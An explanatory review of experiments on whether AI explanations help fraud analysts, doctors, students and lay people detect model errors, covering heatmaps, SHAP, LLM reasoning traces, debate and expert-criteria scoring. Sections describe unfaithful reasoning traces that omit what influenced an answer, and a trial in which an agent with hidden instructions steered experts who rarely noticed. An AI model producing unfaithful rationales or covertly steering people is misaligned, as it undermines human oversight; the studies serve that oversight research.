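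The analysts caught less fraud with every kind of explanation, including the placebos, than with the score alone. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the drop with real explanations may be due to chance. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order and may have become more lenient over time. Still, the results don't support the idea that explanations help professionals catch what they would otherwise miss.

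Explanations did cost time. Analysts took 51 seconds per order with the score, 66 with TreeInterpreter and 67 with SHAP. (These averages charge ten minutes for each order passed to a senior colleague. The score alone saved 28 seconds compared with the order details, and about 22 of those came from passing on fewer orders.)

Explanations also made the analysts more confident. According to the preprint by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Revenue loss was also highest with LIME, though not significantly. With the placebos, the analysts rated their information much lower but decided about as well. They could evidently tell that a placebo was useless, but the real explanations did not improve their decisions.

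Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relies on the same signals as the analysts. If so, an explanation would mostly list things an experienced analyst had already checked. In interviews, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features had matched past decisions, and wanted the explanations to rearrange the screen so they could find relevant details faster. Explanations may also work better outside the middle range, where the model is more certain and its reasons may be clearer.

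### Doctors shown a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the asthma story. The researchers deliberately gave clinicians predictions from systematically biased models and tested whether heatmaps would help them notice. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each participant read nine case descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

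Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians who saw a sound model's predictions and explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline, a gain that includes the benefit of the prediction itself. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to expose a systematic fault in a model, because the participants had the relevant training and were shown the explanations. Another kind of explanation might still expose such a fault, since a readable rule such as "asthma lowers the risk" leaves a doctor less to interpret than a heatmap does.

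Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations made the students more accurate when the algorithm was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmaps. The second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated eight of its studies, about 16%, at low risk of bias, including this one.

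Doctors might get more from explanations in their own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives its reasons in text and marks the relevant region of the skin. Dermatologists trusted it more than the same kind of AI without explanations, and were more confident in their own diagnoses. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites Chanda's group as finding that explanations did not significantly change diagnostic performance. But a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), reports an improvement. This is one of the more encouraging results with experts, though higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the dermatologists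 caught more of the AI's mistakes.

### Lay people and primary care physicians

Xu and colleagues ran two experiments on skin disease, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026. The figures here come from the preprint.

The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. They judged every picture both with and without the AI, which classified 10 of the 12 correctly. With the AI, everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

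| Lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| The same with a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same with similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing only the prediction and confidence, adding a written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right. At these rates, it would rise as long as the AI was wrong on less than about 42% of the pictures. However, lay people would catch more of the AI's mistakes without the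 explanation.

The physicians had a harder task. They typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 conditions. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points.

In the preprint's results, physicians gained the least accuracy with written explanations (17.7 points) and the most with just the prediction and confidence (25.8 points). Zewe gives the same order in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published version. The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The preprint therefore shows no sign that written explanations improve physicians' accuracy more than the prediction and confidence alone, but it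 doesn't establish that they do harm. Its abstract is misleading on this point because, in a passage about these explanations, it describes experienced physicians as "benefiting irrespective of AI accuracy", which could suggest that the explanations helped them.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct diagnoses to lose. Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

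The physicians also often didn't follow the AI's correct advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, while the AI was right in about 79%. In at least 46% of cases, the AI was right and the physician put a different diagnosis first. Counting all three of their diagnoses raises the physicians' accuracy to about 60%, so they often listed the AI's answer second or third. Doctors who rely this little on an AI will seem resistant to its errors even if they can't tell which of its predictions are wrong.

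Since the two groups had different tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant deferential if she gave no right answer on the pictures the AI got wrong. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was also higher among people with less knowledge of skin disease. This is better evidence that expertise protects people from deferring to a wrong AI, but each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, so someone who knew little could easily get them all wrong without having listened to the AI. This problem also affects the finding that deferential people did worse when working alone.

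Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Among physicians given written explanations, seeing the answer first raised the share who deferred to the AI by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study from the lead author's department, presents this as the condition that weakens doctors' resistance. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so the increase amounts to three or four people. Among lay people, the average increase of 8.4 points was not significant. Asking doctors to answer before they see the AI's answer is probably sensible, but these figures only weakly support this.

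### Doctors who could see the outcomes

Doctors who can't spot a faulty system from a single case might still learn about it from their patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, PLOS Digital Health) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

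The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the right rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the right rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
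| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

To judge whether a drug works, a doctor has to know what happens to patients who don't get it. In the first experiment, the physicians treated an average of 27 of the 30 patients with the "highly sensitive" label, so they saw only three go untreated. Acting on the label kept them from seeing most of the evidence that could have corrected it, much as intensive care hid the danger of asthma in the pneumonia records.

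But missing evidence can't explain the whole result. In the second experiment, the physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Most of those patients recovered, yet the physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47. In the first experiment, participants also rated the reliability of the AI's classification, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Neither this rating nor a person's general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

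These physicians did no better than lay people would be expected to do. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier version of the experiments with anonymous internet users. But they had invented the disease and the drug so that nobody could use prior knowledge, and they showed no explanations. The experiments therefore tested whether doctors learn from outcomes, not how well they use what they already know. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and they think participants probably assumed it had. In practice, doctors would also know much more about each patient than a label.

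### Knowledge, seniority, time and confidence

Some experts resist bad advice, and the best-supported reason is their knowledge of the case at hand. The comparison between physicians and students fits this explanation, although its measure is flawed. The newsletter article *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* describes an experiment that also fits. In it, 27% of radiologists and 41% of less experienced physicians gave a wrong diagnosis after receiving inaccurate advice. These figures overstate how many people the advice misled, because some participants would have been wrong without it, presumably more of them in the less experienced group.

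Seniority by itself seems to matter less. Physicians in the two drug experiments averaged 13 and 11 years of experience, compared with six years for those who diagnosed skin disease, but they still accepted the AI's labels. They had no knowledge of the drug, which was invented. This suggests that experience helps by giving physicians facts to check a prediction against, rather than by making them more likely to doubt machines in general. The comparison is loose because the tasks were so different.

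None of these studies tested time pressure by giving some experts less time than others. It may have affected the fraud analysts, whose employer judges them on speed as well as correctness. An explanation that adds 14 to 16 seconds to the review of an order costs money even if it does no other harm, and analysts in a hurry may learn to skip it.

Explanations have raised experts' confidence more consistently than their accuracy. Confidence rose among the fraud analysts, Chanda's dermatologists and, by about three percentage points, the primary care physicians who saw heatmaps or written explanations. Greater confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy, so that a doctor, for example, knows when to ask a colleague. The physicians' confidence may have become more useful in this way, since its correlation with accuracy was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with written explanations. Among lay people,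 written explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. The fraud analysts were more confident with explanations but passed about as many orders to senior colleagues as before.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without questioning it. A law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The evidence suggests that overseers given explanations could still fail to recognise a wrong output, as Jabbour's clinicians did. Making them aware of automation bias may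 not be enough either. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of training on AI, including how to spot its errors, and still anchored on its flawed advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of experiments with an invented diagnostic task, found that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI, so telling overseers how often a particular system fails may work better than general training. A provider could test the intended overseers on cases that include known errors, counting how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

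## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. When asked to justify an answer, it writes reasons in ordinary language, which most people find easier to read than a heatmap or a list of weights. LIME and SHAP can mislead, but they get their weights by running a model on altered inputs and recording what happens. A written rationale involves no such measurement and is only more text from the same model or a different one. A language model can write a good case for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. A doctor cannot tell from the text alone whether the rationale is faithful.

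### Traces, summaries and justifications

Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The model generates its answer as a continuation of the trace, so the trace can affect the answer, although other things may too. A summary is a shorter text produced from the trace, often by a second model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the traces. A model writes a justification after the answer is fixed, so the justification cannot have influenced the answer.

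Researchers can test a trace for faithfulness by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours one option. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the hint in its trace, the trace has left out something that influenced the answer. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", among the evidence that traces are not always faithful. They also cite experiments in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. A reader who finds a mistake in a trace therefore can't be sure the answer is wrong.

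*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examined cases where three models made an error in their written steps but still reached the right answer. It called a recovery faithful if the text corrected the error, and unfaithful if the error stayed in the text. Conditions that made faithful recoveries more common made unfaithful ones rarer, and vice versa, which suggests that different processes produce them. Someone who checked an unfaithful recovery line by line would find a real error and reject a right answer.

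Palod and colleagues also describe a study by Sharma and others in which people who saw each response on its own rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with faithful ones.

### Exam answers that people could not check

Palod and colleagues studied how written explanations affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus $0.25 for every correct judgement.

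The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 whose full traces are available. The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a justification by DeepSeek V3, or arguments by DeepSeek V3 both for and against the answer.

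The paper's main score is false trust, the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong. It differs from overreliance, which is the share of all the wrong answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust rate of about 50%.

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements that were correct |
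|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Answer and justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers don't fully support this. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, and they attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. If traces had only made people more trusting, people would have accepted more of both. People who saw summaries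 also accepted more right answers, and they accepted fewer wrong ones. The conclusion fits justifications best, since people who saw them accepted more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones.

Overreliance was lowest in the group shown two-sided arguments, but this result is uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7.3-point difference from the group without explanations is about one standard error, even if all the judgements are treated as independent. The main text reports no significance tests.

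If the AI were more accurate, people would judge its answers better with traces than with two-sided arguments. If it were right 80% of the time and people still accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge about 69% correctly with traces and about 65% with two-sided arguments.

After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called 83.0% of the justifications helpful, compared with 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. This ranking is nearly the reverse of how much each type of explanation could reveal about how the AI reached its answer. A different model wrote the justifications afterwards, so they contained no record of R1's process. Participants who saw the justifications also caught the smallest share of wrong answers, 42%.

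People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and those who didn't accepted it 35.6% of the time. The published rates imply that people caught about 16% of the wrong answers when they called the trace helpful and about 78% when they didn't. The gap is similar for summaries (29% and 82%), much smaller for justifications (40% and 50%), and slightly reversed for two-sided arguments (55% and 50%).

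Palod and colleagues suggest that people infer an answer is right because its trace resembles the way a human expert works through a problem. That is plausible, but participants rated each explanation after judging the answer, so those who had already decided the answer was right may have been more willing to call the trace helpful. Either way, a developer who selected traces by users' ratings would favour those that accompany errors users miss.

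Explanations helped participants most when they said they couldn't solve a problem. These participants judged 46.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with a trace. Those who said they knew the answer at once judged 80.0% correctly without an explanation, their best result, but only 61.5% with two-sided arguments. These subgroups were presumably small.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 308 people answered general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Xu's lay participants reacted in much the same way to written explanations of skin photographs.

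### Visual puzzles and law school questions

People can reject an AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person replaced with the right one. They ran three experiments with university students and paid them for each right answer.

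Two of the experiments used visual puzzles in which people see eight panels of shapes and choose the ninth from eight options. In the first, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a 1-to-5 scale when they saw the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct student answers was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

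In the second experiment, 100 students were divided into five groups, and the AI was right on six of their ten puzzles. Students who saw a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its estimated probability for each option recovered from 37.5%. These percentages are based on small counts, 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80, because each group had 20 students who each saw four errors. The differences among the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly either.

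The two groups also had different AIs. The answers with written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and those with probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. The students therefore saw different mistakes, and DCNet's may have been easier to notice. Cohen and colleagues conclude only that no form of additional help was clearly better than the AI's answer alone.

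If a program had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer, accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. The researchers calculated this from answers the students had already given, so accuracy might be lower with a new group.

The third experiment gave 80 other students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. This time all the answers came from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right.

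| Students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's own explanations did best on every measure. Students who read them accepted more right answers, corrected more wrong ones, and were more accurate than ChatGPT-5 alone, which scored 60%. This is the strongest evidence here for written explanations, because explanations that only persuaded people would have led them to correct fewer errors.

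Cohen and colleagues suggest that it helps when the question and the explanation are both verbal. Readers can compare each step of the argument with the passage it refers to, whereas they have to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. The model also often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were of little use for spotting errors. But the two tasks also used different AIs and explanations of different quality, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

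The error recovery result also rests on only four wrong answers. If two of them happened to have weak explanations, students would have corrected them easily, and different questions might give another result. The paper reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, so at least one is probably a copying mistake. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the errors.

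### Choices without a right answer

A language model that works as an agent writes code, runs analyses and recommends what to do next, giving reasons along the way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand over such work still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, using a randomised trial with 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions.

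The participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). They estimated how well an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative had worked and recommended whether to expand or end it. This required four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

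Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that people who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent then favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent leaned the other way. The main analysis gave a p-value of 0.069, which came from a more lenient one-sided test, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers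 registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick.

Both options were defensible in every decision, so following the agent was never a mistake. The trial therefore measured deference, and it doesn't show how many errors the same people would have missed. It also compared an agent leaning toward one option with an agent leaning toward the other, so it can't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the effect of its recommendation.

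The agent's explanation is still a clear example of how an explanation can be unfaithful without containing anything false. Its statistical arguments could all be sound, but a coin flip had decided which side the agent would argue for. A participant who checked every argument would have found no errors and still not known why the agent preferred that option.

The participants' own explanations had a similar gap. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. If an organisation asked its analysts to document the reasons for their decisions, those documents would mostly not show how much the agent had influenced the decisions.

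Other researchers have tested deference with answers that were actually wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments from July 2026 by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, with 3,132 participants. People answered difficult questions and could say that they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions, they admitted not knowing much less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Because the suggestions were always wrong, these experiments measure how much harm bad advice does, but not whether people can tell it from good advice.

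### Scoring rationales against experts' criteria

If readers can't easily tell a good rationale from a merely persuasive one, a program might screen rationales before readers see them. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) propose scoring how well a rationale matches the criteria that experts in the field use. They call this expert alignment and treat it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. For example, a model could predict sepsis correctly and report its reasons faithfully, but base the prediction on the patient's demeanour, which clinicians consider a poor guide.

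T-FIX covers seven tasks in medicine, astronomy and psychology. For each task, a language model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria, which ten experts in the three fields then corrected and extended. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid deterioration more likely. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each rationale in four steps:

1. It splits the rationale into single claims.
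2. It discards claims that the patient's data don't support or that don't help explain the prediction. About 77% of claims survive this step.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to, and gives each group 1 if it fully matches the criterion, 0.5 if it partly matches, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. It gives each claim the highest score of any group it belongs to, and averages over all the claims, counting the discarded ones as 0.

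In symbols, the score for a rationale with claims c₁ to cₙ is

(1/n) Σᵢ max { A(Gₖ) : cᵢ ∈ Gₖ }

where Gₖ is the group of claims related to criterion k and A(Gₖ) is that group's score. Suppose a rationale for a sepsis warning has four claims: the patient is 72, her temperature is "a little high", she seems calm, and she is likely to develop sepsis. The first might score 1 and the second 0.5. The third matches no criterion and the fourth only repeats the prediction, so both score 0. The rationale's score is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

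Experts write the criteria once for each task, and the program can then score any number of new rationales. To check the program, annotators reviewed 35 rationales and 295 extracted claims, and their agreement was substantial. Doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the experts, did most of the checking, and the experts also reviewed 10 to 20 claims for their own datasets. They largely agreed with the program's scores, but medicine needed more adjustment than physics or psychology because its criteria often combine several symptoms.

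If a rationale claimed that a patient was low-risk because of her asthma, that claim would score 0 under the criterion that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But a plausible rationale that didn't mention asthma could still score 1, because the score averages over the claims a rationale makes, not the criteria it should address. A high score also doesn't mean the prediction is right, because a patient can meet several criteria for sepsis and never develop it. T-FIX is therefore better suited to comparing models, or finding those that give irrelevant reasons, than to deciding whether to accept one prediction.

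### Critiques and debate

Another approach is to give people reasons to doubt an answer, such as a critique that points out a possible flaw. A critique is most useful when readers can confirm the flaw without knowing the right answer, for example when it identifies the line where a calculation dropped a minus sign. A general warning that the method looks doubtful gives them nothing to check. The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers some support for this. As Palod and colleagues summarise it, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers can notice that two statements contradict each other without knowing which is true.

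But many wrong answers come with no visible contradiction, and a critic that has to find a flaw in every answer will produce false alarms. When the answer is right, the reader also has to notice that the case against it is mistaken. In the exam experiment, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted 67.7% of the right answers, while people who saw traces accepted 75.0%. Palod and colleagues also cite work by Bo and others in which measures against overreliance reduced it but didn't make people better at relying on advice when they should. Presenting both sides resembles an earlier method by Si and colleagues. The title of their 2024 paper describes the main difficulty, which is that language models help people verify claims "except when they are convincingly wrong".

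In a debate, two models defend opposite answers before a human judge, and each can reply to the other. The two-sided arguments in the exam experiment had no replies, and a single model wrote both sides. Proponents of debate hope that a false argument must contain a false step and that the opposing model will point to it. The judge would then need to check only that step instead of solving the whole problem. If one model claims that a falling object gains 50 joules and the other shows that the calculation used grams instead of kilograms, a judge who knows little physics can decide which model is right.

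Debate between two models works only if the judge can check the step they dispute. If they disagree over a theorem she has never heard of, she can only choose the model that sounds more convincing. To show that the debate itself helps, an experiment needs a comparison group that hears a single model defend one answer, which is wrong in a known share of cases.

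## When does an explanation help a person verify a prediction?

Explanations, like debates, may help only when people can check them. Researchers have offered this and other reasons why explanations helped people catch errors in some experiments but not in others. The explanations may contain no new information or give people no way to check the answer, or checking may take more effort than people think it is worth. People may also need more practice and feedback than most experiments gave them.

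### What an explanation can add

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy only when the chance of disease is above 50%.

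They compare real people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each kind of patient has the disease and always makes the best decision with the information available. Given information V, the ideal reasoner's average score is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

where v is what the reasoner learns about one patient, a is the action, s is whether the patient has the disease, and u is the score.

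Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A reasoner who knows nothing about the individual patient should never order a biopsy and scores 0.5. Now suppose the records and X-rays divide patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of disease and the other with a 10% chance. Ordering biopsies only for the first group gives an average score of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, so the information is worth 0.1.

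Adding an explanation to the records and X-rays would not raise this score. A program computes the explanation from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so an ideal reasoner who has both learns nothing new from it. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any decision. The prediction adds nothing either if the reasoner has all the data the model used.

An explanation can still help real people if it gets them to notice or use information they would otherwise miss. In the apartment experiment, the note about unusual layouts did this, although it only pointed out what participants could already see.

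Chen and colleagues argued that people need their own intuitions about a task to find a model's errors. They ran experiments with simulated predictions so that they could control whether those intuitions applied. Participants agreed with the predictions more often when their intuitions were useless, and also when an explanation matched their intuitions. Neither result shows that participants became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations would help with that only if they matched people's intuitions more often when the prediction is right than when it is wrong.

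### Estimating the possible benefit in advance

Guo and colleagues propose calculating three quantities when testing an explanation. X is all the data about a case, and A is the decision a person makes without the explanation.

- The theoretic value, R(X) − R(nothing), is the most that anyone could gain from information about individual cases. It doesn't depend on the explanation at all. If it is close to zero, no explanation can be expected to help much.
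- The human-complementary value, R(X) − R(A), is how much of the useful information is missing from people's own decisions.
- The behavioural value is the difference between people's actual average scores with and without the explanation.

A developer can also calculate how much the ideal reasoner would gain from seeing the explanation in addition to the person's decision, R(A and explanation) − R(A). The calculation requires only a pilot study in which people work without explanations.

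They tried the method on medical records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any information about the patient. Examples of similar patients carried more information by themselves than LIME or SHAP did, but all of them carried far less than the full data. (This was only a demonstration, since a set of rules applied to radiology reports stood in for the doctors' decisions.)

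They also re-analysed two experiments on people. In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The participants' decisions contained little useful information, and the highlighted words or similar reviews could have supplied about a quarter to two fifths of what was missing. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews, explanations could have supplied almost none of the information missing from people's decisions.

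The results fit this pattern. Explanations raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points on the hotel reviews and changed it by between −2 and +1 points on the beer and book reviews. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted the beer and book result, but they did the calculation after they knew that result.

In the hotel review study, highlighting random words raised participants' accuracy by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), nearly as much as highlighting the words that mattered to the model, even though random highlights can't show which reviews are fake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists this study among those in which the AI was much better at the task than the participants. Participants may therefore have become more accurate just by accepting more predictions. The behavioural value can't distinguish this from using the information in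 an explanation.

In their last test, an audit, Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A third language model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the judge. It received a piece of text, a continuation by one of the two models, and descriptions of one to five of that model's internal features from a sparse autoencoder, and had to identify which kind of training the model had received. Three features contained nearly all the information that an ideal reasoner could use. The judge gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points from three, and 4 points from five, so it left most of the available information unused. People might do better or worse than this judge.

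### What an odd explanation is worth

Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 predictions, of which 10% are wrong. The explanation looks odd to her for 60% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones.

| Explanation | Wrong predictions | Right predictions | Chance that the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks odd | 60 | 180 | 60/240 = 25% |
| Looks normal | 40 | 720 | 40/760 = 5.3% |

The explanations are informative, because a prediction is almost five times as likely to be wrong when its explanation is odd as when it is normal. But three quarters of the predictions with odd explanations are right. If these are yes-or-no predictions and the doctor reverses every one that has an odd explanation, she corrects 60 errors and introduces 180. Her accuracy is then 78%, compared with 90% if she had accepted every prediction.

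Reversing predictions that have odd explanations would improve accuracy only if such explanations were more than nine times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. Here they are only three times as common. Reversing these predictions could still make sense if accepting a wrong prediction did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

It is better to use odd explanations to decide which cases to examine more closely. Suppose the doctor gets 85% of cases right when she works through them herself. If she accepts the 760 predictions with normal explanations and works through the other 240 cases, she gets 720 + 204 = 924 right. That is more than the model's 900, and more than the 850 she would get right by working through every case. This approach beats accepting every prediction as long as she is right in more than 75% of the odd cases, though these may be harder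 than average. She might choose the cases to examine just as well by using a confidence score.

The example also illustrates two problems that Fok and Weld describe. The 40 wrong predictions with normal explanations look plausible, so nothing prompts the doctor to question them. The 180 correct predictions with odd explanations are right for the wrong reason. Even if she doesn't reject them, she has to work through those cases from the beginning, so the model saves her no time.

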